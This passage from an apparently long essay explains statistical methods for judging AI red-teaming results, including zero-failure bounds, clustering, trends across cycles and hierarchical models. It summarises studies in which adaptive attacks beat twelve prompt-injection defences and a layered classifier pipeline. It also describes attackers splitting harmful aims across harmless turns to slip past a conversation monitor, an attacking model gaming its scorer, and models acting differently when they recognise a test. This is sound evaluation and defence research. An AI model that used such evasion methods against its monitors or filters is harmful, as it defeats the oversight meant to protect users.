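This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The rule of three gives nearly the same answer without a calculator. After *n* failures and no successes, the bound is about 3 ÷ *n*, here 5%, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend the rule to surgeons who have operated on more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication. They credit it to Hanley, who wrote about such cases with Lippman-Hand in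 *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983).

Software may report an upper limit of 6.0% for the same 60 failures. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* explains that an ordinary 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. With zero wins there can be no error at the lower end, so the upper limit is a 97.5% bound. A developer who switched from a 97.5% bound to a 95% bound between cycles could lower its reported figure from 6.0% to 4.9% without improving its guardrails.

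A bound of 4.9% per attempt may also be less reassuring than it looks, because real attackers can keep trying. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with 95% confidence that such an attacker has at most a 5% chance of succeeding, the shop would need about 5,840 attempts without a win.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism of the rule of three accumulates when people combine the bounds from several zero results. Suppose the shop's attackers try each of the ten codes 60 times and never win. Each code then has an upper bound of 4.9%. If the shop combines these bounds, it will conclude that an attacker who tries every code once could have a 39% chance of getting at least one. But the shop has in effect watched 60 attackers each try every code once and fail, so the upper bound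 on that chance is 4.9%.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) object to reporting only an upper bound, because cautious bounds can backfire when people use them in later calculations. They argue that it is better to include everything already known. In Bayesian statistics, this prior knowledge is expressed as a probability for each possible rate before the new data arrive. If the shop starts by treating all rates as equally likely, its upper limit after 60 failures is 4.8%. If it gives its earlier 10% rate the weight of twenty attempts with two wins, the limit is 5.9% and the best estimate is 2.5%. The shop has to state how much it trusts the earlier cycle, and a sceptic can put in a different number.

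### When attempts resemble each other

The calculations so far treat the 60 attempts as independent, but six people made them. An attacker who fails with one plea will often reword it and fail again, and a skilled attacker may win several times with variations on one idea. Ten attempts by one person therefore contain less information than one attempt by each of ten people.

Evaluations have the same problem when they ask several questions about a single passage of text. Miller uses the clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of results from the same group. When he applied it to a reading-comprehension test called DROP, the standard error was 3.05 times as large as the naive one. Since the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, the test gave about a ninth as much information as the same number of independent questions would have.

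If every attacker makes the same number of attempts, *m*, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Here ρ is the intra-class correlation, which measures how alike one attacker's results are. It is 0 if an attacker's results are no more alike than those of different people, and 1 if each attacker either always wins or always fails. If ρ is 0.3, the factor for the shop is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so its 60 attempts count as 60 ÷ 3.7, or about 16, independent attempts. The upper bound after no wins rises from 4.9% to about 17%.

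Asking the same six people to work longer would help very little. With ρ at 0.3, their attempts can never count as more than 6 ÷ 0.3 = 20 independent ones, so the bound can't fall below about 14% however many attempts they make. Sixty people making one attempt each would bring it back to 4.9%. The shop's comparison of 10% and 5% also needs 3.7 times as many attempts, or about 1,600 per cycle from roughly 160 attackers.

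The shop can't estimate ρ from a cycle without wins, since every attacker has the same result. It has to use a value from an earlier cycle or try several. Six groups are also too few for Miller's formula to be reliable. When Bowyer and colleagues simulated small grouped evaluations, the formula produced intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that allowed for the groups had the right coverage at every sample size. Free software already makes adjustments of this kind, so developers have little excuse for ignoring the problem. *evalci* (2026) presents one such program and describes every routine in it as decades old.

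### Techniques the red team has not seen

A red team can also estimate how much it has missed. Suppose a larger cycle produces 40 wins, and 12 of them each used a technique that no other win used. The Good–Turing estimate is that about 12 ÷ 40, or 30%, of further wins would use a technique the team has not yet seen succeed.

Good (1953) published the method for animals in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* and gave Alan Turing much of the credit. If a sample of *N* animals contains *n*₁ species that appear exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about *n*₁ ÷ *N*. The shop's 40 wins show why. If they were shuffled, the last one would use a new technique only if that technique appeared nowhere else among the 40. This is true of 12 wins, so the chance that the last one is new is 12 in 40.

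The estimate depends on how finely the shop sorts its wins by technique. If posing as a manager and posing as a cashier count as different techniques, more techniques will appear only once and the estimate will rise. If both count as posing as staff, it will fall. So the shop has to set its categories before it looks at the results.

The method can set a limit even when a campaign finds no faults. In fuzzing, testers can record which path through the program each input follows. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if no error has appeared, the estimated chance of discovering something new is also an upper limit on the chance of exposing an error, because an error would itself be new. This is harder to apply to a language model because its answers vary. The shop could sort its failed attempts by technique, but a technique that failed 50 times might succeed on the next try,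 so the first win could come from a technique already on the list.

Good assumed a random sample, but attackers build on whatever has nearly worked. Many fuzzers do the same by modifying inputs that produced interesting behaviour. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the result adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular error rises during the campaign, so early failures to find it make the program look safer than it is. Böhme's earlier experiments had given good results despite this bias, but the later paper treats it as the main problem and proposes new estimators. Those estimators are for fuzzers, which choose inputs by rules that a researcher can inspect, whereas human attackers swap tips and change their minds without following such rules.

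### Attackers who choose after seeing the defence

All these limits apply to the attack distribution the red team sampled. A Wilson interval limits the average success rate over that distribution, and the Good–Turing estimate assumes that further wins come from it. But people who attack the released system can study the defence first, and they will use the available attack that works best against it. That attack's success rate can be far higher than the average.

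Suppose one trick always obtains a code, one attempt in 1,000 uses it, and every other attack fails. A red team making 10,000 attempts would expect about ten wins. With ten wins, it would report a win rate of 0.1% with an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%. That interval is narrow and correct, but if attackers then learn of the trick and use nothing else, the win rate will be 100%. A hundred times as many attempts would only have measured the 0.1% more precisely.

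In this example the team at least saw the trick work and could repair the fault. When a campaign finds nothing, the same reasoning shows which attacks it has ruled out. Let *u* be the upper bound on the average win rate, *q* the share of attempts that use a particular kind of attack, and *r* that attack's win rate. This attack alone contributes *q* × *r* to the average, so *q* × *r* can't exceed *u*, and *r* can't exceed *u* ÷ *q*. The table applies this bound to campaigns without a win, assuming independent attempts.

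| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the average win rate | Upper bound for an attack used in 1% of attempts | Upper bound for an attack never used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 100% | 100% |
| 600 | 0.50% | 50% | 100% |
| 6,000 | 0.05% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | 0.5% | 100% |

A larger campaign helps against uncommon attacks. After 60 failures, an attack that makes up 1% of attempts could still succeed every time, but after 60,000 it could succeed at most once in 200 tries. The last column never changes, because an attack that nobody on the red team would use has a *q* of zero. Attackers who look for ways around a defence are likely to use attacks of this last kind, particularly if the developer has already fixed those in the other columns.

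*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) shows how much a change of distribution can matter. It tests six published defences, most of them designed and evaluated against attacks that add odd, machine-generated text to a request. One defence uses a language model to score how improbable a text is and flags high scores. In the study that introduced it, nearly 90% of the strings from one such attack scored above a threshold of 1,000. Pratap and colleagues instead used 100 publicly available prompts that read as ordinary, fluent language, and this defence caught none of them in 3,000 trials.

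A monitor that follows a whole conversation and adds up signs of harmful intent missed 87.9% of the successful attacks, because the attackers had spread their aims over several harmless-looking turns. Some of the defences have mathematical guarantees, but these hold only for attacks of an assumed form. The prompts came from public collections, so nobody had tuned them to these defences. An attacker who knows which defence is in place can search for its weakness, and a number of published defences have failed this way.

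### Whether a diverse red team can sample future attacks

A developer might reply that few attacks are completely new, so a varied enough red team will use early versions of whatever attackers try next, and the limits will cover future attacks too. This is partly right. Many attacks combine familiar techniques, and trying an attack in even a small share of the attempts puts some limit on its success rate. A red team can also come closer to later attackers if the developer tells it how the defence works and gives it time to respond.

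But testing many kinds of attack takes many attempts. Suppose the shop lists 100 kinds and wants an upper bound of 5% on the win rate of each. It needs 59 independent failures for every kind, or 5,900 in all. If it wants 95% confidence that all 100 bounds hold together, a standard correction raises the requirement to 149 failures for each kind, or 14,900 in all. Even then, the results cover only the kinds on the list. If the shop instead makes one attempt of each kind, it learns almost nothing about any of them, since a single failure is compatible with a win rate of 95%.

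A large red-teaming programme can still lack the right people. Outside experts found universal jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues' paid attackers had missed.

The shop can test part of the developer's reply by recruiting a second red team separately and having it attack the same version of the system. The Good–Turing estimate from the first team's results is that 30% of the second team's wins will use techniques the first team had not seen succeed, or about 12 wins out of 40. If 28 of the 40 do, the first team's attacks were much less varied than its own results suggested. *The number of new species covered when a sample is increased* sets out the theory for a second sample of this kind, which must come from the same population as the first. The system must not be repaired before the second team attacks it, because repairs block known techniques and would raise the share of new ones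 even if the two teams were equally inventive.

A result close to 12 would support the claim that the first team covered most of what such attackers could do at the time. It would not support the same claim about attackers a year later, who will have newer methods and a repaired system to study.

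## How many cycles a trend needs

A developer has to keep running new cycles to learn how its safeguards fare against future attackers. Each cycle tests one version of the system against one group of attackers, using the attack methods of the time. Five cycles therefore give five data points on a trend, whether each cycle contained a hundred attempts or a hundred thousand.

Kaur (2026), of APIsec Research Labs, applies similar reasoning to a single campaign in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. A hundred attempts by one expert, each shaped by the result of the one before, count as one trial. An independent repeat requires a different person to start again with nothing carried over. Kaur considers counting the attempts separately the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse these statistics in its own favour.

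Published figures can leave the unit of evidence unclear. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model, which reports four bad results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card counts results by prompt. Readers can calculate an interval for the share of prompts that produce bad results (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the share of responses that are bad, even though responses are what users receive.

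### Variation within and between cycles

Suppose the shoe shop makes 100 fresh attacks in each cycle, and attackers would win 28% of the time over many cycles. Chance in individual attempts makes each cycle's measured win rate vary around that cycle's underlying rate, with a standard error of √(0.28 × 0.72 ÷ 100), or 4.5 percentage points. More attempts per cycle reduce this within-cycle variation.

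The underlying value also changes from one cycle to the next. One team may include an unusually gifted attacker, or somebody may publish a new trick the week before testing starts. This is the between-cycle variation. If it has a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error of the average over five cycles is

√((8² + 4.5²) ÷ 5) ≈ 4.1 points.

Making 1,000 attempts per cycle cuts the 4.5 to 1.4, but the standard error only falls to 3.6 points. However many attempts the shop adds, it can't get below 8 ÷ √5, which is also about 3.6. More cycles help much more:

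| Cycles | Attempts per cycle | Total attempts | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.1 points |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 3.2 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |

Ten small cycles give a better estimate than five cycles with ten times as many attempts in total. The shop's first 500 attempts give about as much information about the long-run rate as 120 independent attempts would, and the 5,000 give about as much as 153.

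NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards institute published in February 2026, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks. A model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions is a different measure from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Similarly, the shop might make enough attempts to prove that attackers did worse in its second cycle than in its first, and still not know whether the next team would do worse too.

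### A trend over five cycles

The shop's fresh attacks win 30, 27, 31, 24 and 26 times per 100 over five cycles. The last two figures are the lowest, so a developer might well present them as progress.

The least-squares line through the five points falls by 1.1 points per cycle. The points scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2.7, which gives the slope a standard error of 2.7 ÷ √10, or 0.84. To get a 95% margin, the shop multiplies this by 3.2, from the *t* distribution, instead of the 1.96 it would use for a large sample. The multiplier is larger because the shop has estimated the scatter from only five points, after already using them to set the height and slope of the line. The interval runs from −3.8 to +1.6 points per cycle, so the data are compatible with fairly rapid improvement, no change, or safeguards that are getting worse.

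The multiplier is much larger with fewer cycles. If the shop had calculated the slope after each cycle from the third onwards, it would have found the following:

| Cycles completed | Slope per cycle | *t* multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +0.5 | 12.7 | −25.2 to +26.2 |
| 4 | −1.4 | 4.3 | −7.5 to +4.7 |
| 5 | −1.1 | 3.2 | −3.8 to +1.6 |

The UK AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. A line always fits two points perfectly, so there is no scatter from which to calculate an interval.

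The shop's series is also unusually smooth. Chance in individual attempts would typically produce a scatter of about 4.5 points on its own, and between-cycle variation of 8 points would bring the total scatter to about 9.2. The margin of error on a five-cycle slope would then typically be about 9 points per cycle in either direction. Even if the true rate fell by five points every cycle, from 28% to 8%, the shop usually couldn't show that it had fallen.

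A simpler test uses only the order of the results. If nothing has changed between cycles and there are no ties, every order is equally likely. The chance that the rates fall every time is then 1/6 for three cycles, 1/24 for four and 1/120 for five, so three falling rates are weak evidence of a trend. A developer that tracks six unrelated measures over three cycles should expect one of them to fall every time by luck.

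A series fails the strict-order test if even one rate is out of order, as the 31 is in the shop's series. The Mann–Kendall test instead counts the pairs of cycles in which the later rate is lower. The shop has seven such pairs out of ten, but an unchanged system would produce seven or more about 24% of the time, so this test doesn't establish a trend either.

### Cycles without a win

A developer whose attackers never win has no slope to estimate, but it can still use the number of cycles without a win to estimate the chance of a win in the next one. If *k* comparable, independent cycles contain no wins, the 95% upper bound on the chance of at least one win in the next cycle is 1 − 0.05^(1/*k*), the same calculation as for single attempts. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a Bayesian alternative. If a development method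 has succeeded in all *n* of its past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). Applied to *k* cycles without a win, the formula gives an expected chance of 1 ÷ (*k* + 2) that the next cycle contains a win.

| Cycles without a win | 95% upper bound on a win in the next | Expected chance, starting from ignorance |
|---|---|---|
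| 3 | 63% | 20% |
| 5 | 45% | 14% |
| 10 | 26% | 8% |
| 59 | 5% | 1.6% |

At four cycles a year, 59 cycles would take nearly 15 years.

If attempts are independent, three cycles of 100 attempts with no wins put the win rate below about 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. This is equivalent to an upper bound of 63% on the chance that a fourth cycle of 100 attempts contains at least one win. If attempts within each cycle resemble one another, the 1% bound is too low, but the 63% bound still holds as long as the cycles themselves are independent.

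Kaur's analysis gives a more hopeful view of small numbers of campaigns. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a team would succeed in 90% of campaigns against an unsafe system and 10% against an acceptable one. A clean campaign, meaning one without a win, is then nine times as likely if the system is acceptable, and three in a row are 729 times as likely. For a second team with success rates of 90% and 85%, a clean campaign is only 1.5 times as likely if the system is acceptable. A regulator who started from even odds and considered releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would want the evidence to favour safety by a factor of at least 100. That would take three clean campaigns with the first team and twelve with the second.

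This is consistent with the 63% bound, which allows for every possible win rate, whereas Kaur's calculation compares only two. The calculation requires knowing both rates. Kaur recommends measuring the first with a positive control, a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. The shop could use its unrepaired system. The second rate is harder to estimate, because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. A model that behaves differently when it recognises a test would also make the control misleading. Successive cycles run by the same team aren't independent repeats in Kaur's sense, because the team remembers what it tried last time.

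### When the cycles are not alike

Even a bound of 63% assumes that the chance of a win is the same in every cycle. But the developer repairs the system after each cycle and sometimes replaces the model. If the shop changes its model after the third cycle, its five results form one series of three and another of two. Littlewood and Strigini describe the same difficulty for engineers who rely on the record of earlier products. They ask whether building automatic landing software is similar enough to building flight control software, and point out that no convincing measure of similarity exists.

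Attackers also learn. If repairs alone would lower the fresh-attack win rate by four points per cycle and the attackers' experience raises it by three, the measured slope will be −1 point per cycle. The developer might conclude that its repairs hardly matter and stop making them, after which the rate would rise by three points per cycle. A slope near zero can mean either that neither side is improving or that both are improving at the same speed.

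Regression to the mean can make a useless repair look effective. With a long-run win rate of 28% and a total standard deviation of 9.2 points, about one cycle in ten will exceed 40% by chance. Such a result will probably prompt a major repair. If the repair does nothing and the cycles are independent, the next win rate will still average 28%, and it will be below 40% about nine times in ten. Comparing the new rate with the average of all earlier cycles reduces this problem. Having the same attackers test the old and new versions side by side removes most of it.

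A developer can also mislead itself by stopping when the result looks good. Suppose it runs up to five cycles and announces success as soon as one has a win rate below 20%. If the safeguards never improve, each cycle still has about a 19% chance of meeting that target, so the developer has nearly a two-thirds chance of announcing success. It could avoid this by fixing the number of cycles in advance, or by using a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

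### Reliability growth in software

Engineers have long faced a similar question about programs that they repeatedly test and repair. A software reliability growth model uses the running times between past failures to estimate how long the program will run before it fails again. Littlewood and Strigini call these models "sophisticated forms of extrapolation". They report that the models can often predict modest levels of reliability accurately, provided that engineers check several models against the program's own record to see which to trust.

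Littlewood and Strigini also found consistently diminishing returns. After the 40th failure of a command and control system, the program had run for 6,380 units of time, and a model estimated an average of 289 units until the next failure. After the 130th failure, the figures were 74,364 and 1,054. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, while the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. They explain that faults which cause frequent failures tend to appear early, so later repairs remove faults that matter less and take longer to find. They cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

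Red teams tend to find the easiest tricks in the first cycles, so their win rate may fall quickly at first and then level off. A straight line fitted to the early cycles will therefore probably underestimate the win rate in later ones.

Fixes can introduce new faults in ordinary software too, but most reliability growth models assume that every fix works, or else average out the setbacks. Littlewood and Strigini think developers can become confident in a fix only by running the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. For some large systems, repairs eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. A developer who retrains a model after every cycle has the same reason for caution, because a clean record before retraining doesn't show that the new version is at least as good.

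Littlewood and Strigini also show that if an engineer starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that it will fail within the next 1,000. By the same reasoning, after three cycles without a win, there is an even chance of at least one win in the next four. Testing can support a much stronger claim only if the engineer already had strong grounds to believe it. In one of their examples, an engineer who wants to claim a median of a million hours to failure after testing for 1,000 hours must more or less believe that figure from the start.

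The comparison with software breaks down because attackers, unlike ordinary users, can search for a rare fault and then use nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini study failures in ordinary use, where the frequency of a fault depends on how often users happen to trigger it. They require test cases to be statistically representative of that use, and warn that a program's reliability in one environment can't be predicted from tests in another. Removing the most frequent faults first makes a program steadily more reliable for its users, but it may do little to stop an attacker who needs only one of those that remain. Publishing a jailbreak can also turn a rare fault into a common one overnight, which a growth model fitted to earlier cycles would not predict.

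Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message of their earlier paper still valid after about twenty years. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checked the results could be trusted. Automated red-teaming similarly makes attempts easy to run, but the range of attacks and the judge's errors remain as limits. Littlewood and Strigini also object to readers who say they set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the claim, the confidence required and the evidence available. Likewise, 59 cycles is the number needed to support one particular claim, a chance below 5% with 95% confidence, when the developer has no other evidence.

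### Hierarchical models

A team that can't run dozens of cycles can use the ones it has more efficiently by fitting a hierarchical model. The model treats each cycle's underlying win rate as a draw from a wider distribution, and estimates the rates and the distribution together. It moves each cycle's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when that cycle's own data are weak, which is called partial pooling.

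Suppose a cycle has 40 wins in 100 attempts, and the long-run rate is 28%. If underlying rates vary between cycles by 8 points, about three quarters of the deviation is likely to be real, and the model estimates the cycle's underlying rate at 37%. If they vary by only 2 points, most of the deviation is probably luck, and the estimate is 30%. This adjustment corrects for the part of regression to the mean that comes from luck in individual attempts, but it doesn't separate the effect of the safeguards from that of the attackers in the difference that remains.

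*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of such models, with free software from the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions correctly. Pooling all the questions gives about 78%, because most are about reasoning. The hierarchical model estimates overall performance as midway between the two subjects, with a much wider interval. A developer with one very large cycle and four small ones needs the same kind of model, because a pooled average would mostly reflect the large cycle.

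The beta-binomial model, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses for benchmark tasks of different sizes, is a natural choice for counts of wins. It gives each task, or here each cycle, its own success probability, and uses data from the other cycles to steady the estimates for cycles with little data. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares hierarchical Bayesian models with three simpler methods. Methods that ignored the grouping of the data gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between models that weren't real. On a test of AI agents, the hierarchical model's estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than estimates from resampling whole groups. That stability is useful, but a strong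 prior can keep estimates stable even when the prior is wrong.

The prior matters most for the between-cycle variation, because each cycle gives the shop only one underlying rate from which to estimate it. Gelman (2006), in *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, shows that even priors meant to be neutral can have a large effect when there are few groups. A prior that treats every possible standard deviation between groups as equally likely gives a usable answer only with at least three groups, and Gelman worries that with four or five it will overestimate the variation. A popular alternative, intended to add almost no information, strongly constrained the answer in an example with eight schools. For small numbers of groups, Gelman recommends a weakly informative prior, which rules out absurd values but deliberately contains less information than people have.

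The shop's five cycles show how much this choice can matter. Their win rates vary less than luck alone would suggest, so the best single estimate of the between-cycle standard deviation is zero. But if the shop ignores any trend and treats all values as equally likely beforehand, there is about a 5% chance that the true figure is above 10 points. If it uses the same data with a prior that expects values of around 2 points or less (a half-normal distribution with a scale of 2), there is a 5% chance that the true figure is above about 3 points. A sixth cycle with 40 wins would be surprising if the true figure were 3 points, but not if it were 10.

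Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating results from the prior before fitting the model, to check that it implies plausible data. The shop could also publish its conclusion under several priors. If the safeguards appear to improve under only one of them, readers will know that the conclusion came largely from the prior.

Records of comparable cycles at other companies would be a better basis for the prior, but developers publish little useful data. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no measure of how closely results within a test resembled one another.

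## Experiments that test published defences with new attacks

Running enough cycles to establish a trend takes years. Researchers can test how well a published defence handles new attacks more quickly by measuring attackers' win rate against it twice, first with known attacks and then with attacks that are new to it or designed to beat it. They leave the defence unchanged in between, so any real difference between the two rates must come from the attacks, the goals, the attack budget or the judge.

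The new attacks can be more or less demanding. Suppose the shoe shop wants to test its filter for messages that claim to come from staff. It could write unfamiliar kinds of messages without considering the filter. It could let attackers practise with the filter off, then send their best messages through it. Or it could let them practise with the filter on and revise whatever it blocks, which would make the attack adaptive. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, began by tuning attacks on an undefended version of Google's Gemini 2.0 and then trying the same attacks against each defence. They call this a non-adaptive test because the attacks may be strong but were developed without the defence.

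### Earlier failures in image recognition

Researchers who study image classifiers learned the value of adaptive attacks from a series of failed defences. An adversarial example is an image altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting such images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner followed in 2018 with *Obfuscated gradients give a false sense of security*. Standard attacks use the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's answer. A defence can spoil this information without correcting the classifier's mistakes. Standard attacks then fail, and the defence looks strong until an attacker finds a way around the spoiled gradient. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues published *On adaptive attacks to adversarial example defenses* in 2020.

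Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, cite the 2018 and 2020 papers as evidence that defences from leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. They add that training a classifier on a fixed set of attacks did not protect it from other attacks. Training helped only when it kept generating new attacks against the classifier as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack it generated. A developer that retrains its model on the last cycle's winning messages is also training on a fixed set of attacks.

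### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, argue that researchers forgot this lesson when they turned to language models. Many test a defence with a fixed list of old attacks, or with a general attack program not adapted to the defence. The team therefore chose twelve defences and adapted its attacks to each one. The study appeared in October 2025 and is in the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference.

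The defences work in four ways. Some change the instructions the model receives. Prompt Sandwiching, for example, repeats the user's request after any untrusted material so that the model keeps following it. Some train the model on examples of attacks, and others add a filter to detect them. The remaining two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on a secret. Data Sentinel instructs a detector model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the material it is checking, and treats a failure as a sign that the material contains instructions. MELON runs an agent a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same action in both runs.

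Nasr and colleagues describe an adaptive attack as a loop in which the attacker proposes messages, scores how close each came to working, selects the best and updates the approach. They ran this loop in four ways. Gradient attacks use the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for messages that come closer to the goal. Search keeps a pool of promising messages and uses a language model to write variations on them. Human red teamers rely on their own judgement. Nasr and colleagues did not use all four methods against any one defence. They tested Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel, for example, only with reinforcement learning.

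Nasr and colleagues chart the following win rates:

| Defence | How it works | Known attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Instructions | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Instructions | 21% | 95% |
| RPO | Instructions | 0% | 99% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | 8% | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | 62% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 5% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
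| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 0% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret | 0% | 80% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% |

Adaptive attacks reached at least 90% against nine of the twelve. PIGuard did best, and attackers still beat it 71% of the time.

The rates for known attacks were not all measured the same way. Some come from the original papers, and others from the team's own runs of fixed attacks. Nasr and colleagues say most of the original papers reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's developers reported 2% on a benchmark where the team measured 5%. The chart shows 0% for Model Armor, but the paper's detailed results give 28% when it is used with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The 80% for Data Sentinel instead measures how accurately the model carried out the attacker's task in place of the user's, and an undefended model did about as well.

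### The same attacker with and without a defence

The two columns also differ in attack budget. For the defences tested on AgentDojo, the fixed attack was a single ready-made template, while the search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. AgentDojo is a prompt-injection benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as handling email. Some of the rise would therefore have happened even if the attackers had ignored the defence and simply tried more often. A fairer comparison uses the same search on the same model with no defence, and Nasr and colleagues ran this as well, on 80 scenarios:

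| Defence | Search win rate, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search win rate, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| MELON | 89% | 71% | 58% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 49% | 39% |

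With Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of the defences did little to hinder an attacker with this budget. PIGuard helped most, but it also roughly halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

The fixed attack never beat GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, but the search beat the undefended model in three out of four scenarios. A developer that relied on the fixed attack would have wrongly concluded that the model needed no protection. Spotlighting and PIGuard reduced the search's win rate on this model by more than sampling luck over 80 scenarios would easily explain, although the researchers warn that results vary a good deal between runs of the search. They believe a larger budget would overcome these defences too, but they did not test this.

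### People against the same defences

The human red-teaming was a competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. The organisers hid the names of the models and didn't say when a defence was in place. Together, the participants beat every challenge.

People and the search program both attempted 29 of the scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all 29, and the program succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them could work on a scenario while the program had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

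The competition's win rates per submission are much harder to interpret. Participants won 9.3% of their submissions against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 23.8% when PromptGuard was protecting it. With Spotlighting, in a different scenario, the rate rose from 28.8% to 43.7%. The defences may have made the model weaker, but participants may instead have differed in skill or effort between the undefended and defended challenges, or used in one what they had learned in the other. A red team with only these rates could easily draw the wrong conclusion about a defence.

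Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, because automated attackers exploit mistakes in scoring. In one trial, the attacking model learned to raise its score by making the target repeat a long string. This exploited a known tendency of language models and gave no information about the defence.

### Agents and layered safeguards

The pattern also appears in defences chosen by other researchers. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested eight defences on two types of agent. Their adaptive attacks consistently succeeded more than half the time, which was more often than attacks on the undefended agents had. The defences didn't necessarily make the agents more vulnerable, since the attacks on undefended agents presumably hadn't been tuned in the same way.

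A developer may hope that several safeguards together will stop attacks that would defeat each one alone. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *STACK*, for the research organisation FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute. In their pipeline, one classifier screens the user's request, a model answers it, and another classifier screens the answer. They tried three published attacks on a set of clearly harmful requests. None of the attacks succeeded on any request, although the strongest had 40 tries at each.

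McKenzie and colleagues then looked for weaknesses in each component separately and combined what they found into one attack, which succeeded 71% of the time. This was the best of the four combinations they tested, but the conditions favoured the defence because the researchers had set the classifiers to reject 15% of harmless requests, a rate they consider impractically high for most uses.

Without the classifiers, the combined attack did worse than the strongest ordinary attack. A red team that chose attacks by testing them on the model alone would therefore have preferred the ordinary attack, which never gets through the full pipeline.

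### One round against fifteen

*Adaptive Adversaries*, a benchmark by Jain, Hartmann and Li presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, comes closer to isolating the effect of adaptation. It uses the same 21 scenarios, attacking models, defending models and scoring throughout. The win rate is between 0% and 1% when only the attacker's first message counts, but rises to between 8.3% and 19.0% when the attacker can see the replies and change approach over 15 rounds.

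But the extra rounds also give the attacker more tries, and the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Fifteen independent tries with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, so repetition alone could account for much of the increase. To measure how much adaptation helps, researchers would have to compare these results with those from 15 opening messages written without seeing any replies.

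In the same benchmark, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best of them found alone, so testing with a single attacker can miss many weaknesses. A model that resists most attacks overall can also be weak in a particular scenario. Attackers won 8.3% of the time overall against Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.1% against GPT-5.4, but in one scenario they won 60% of the time against Opus and 7% against GPT-5.4.

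### Public and private prompts

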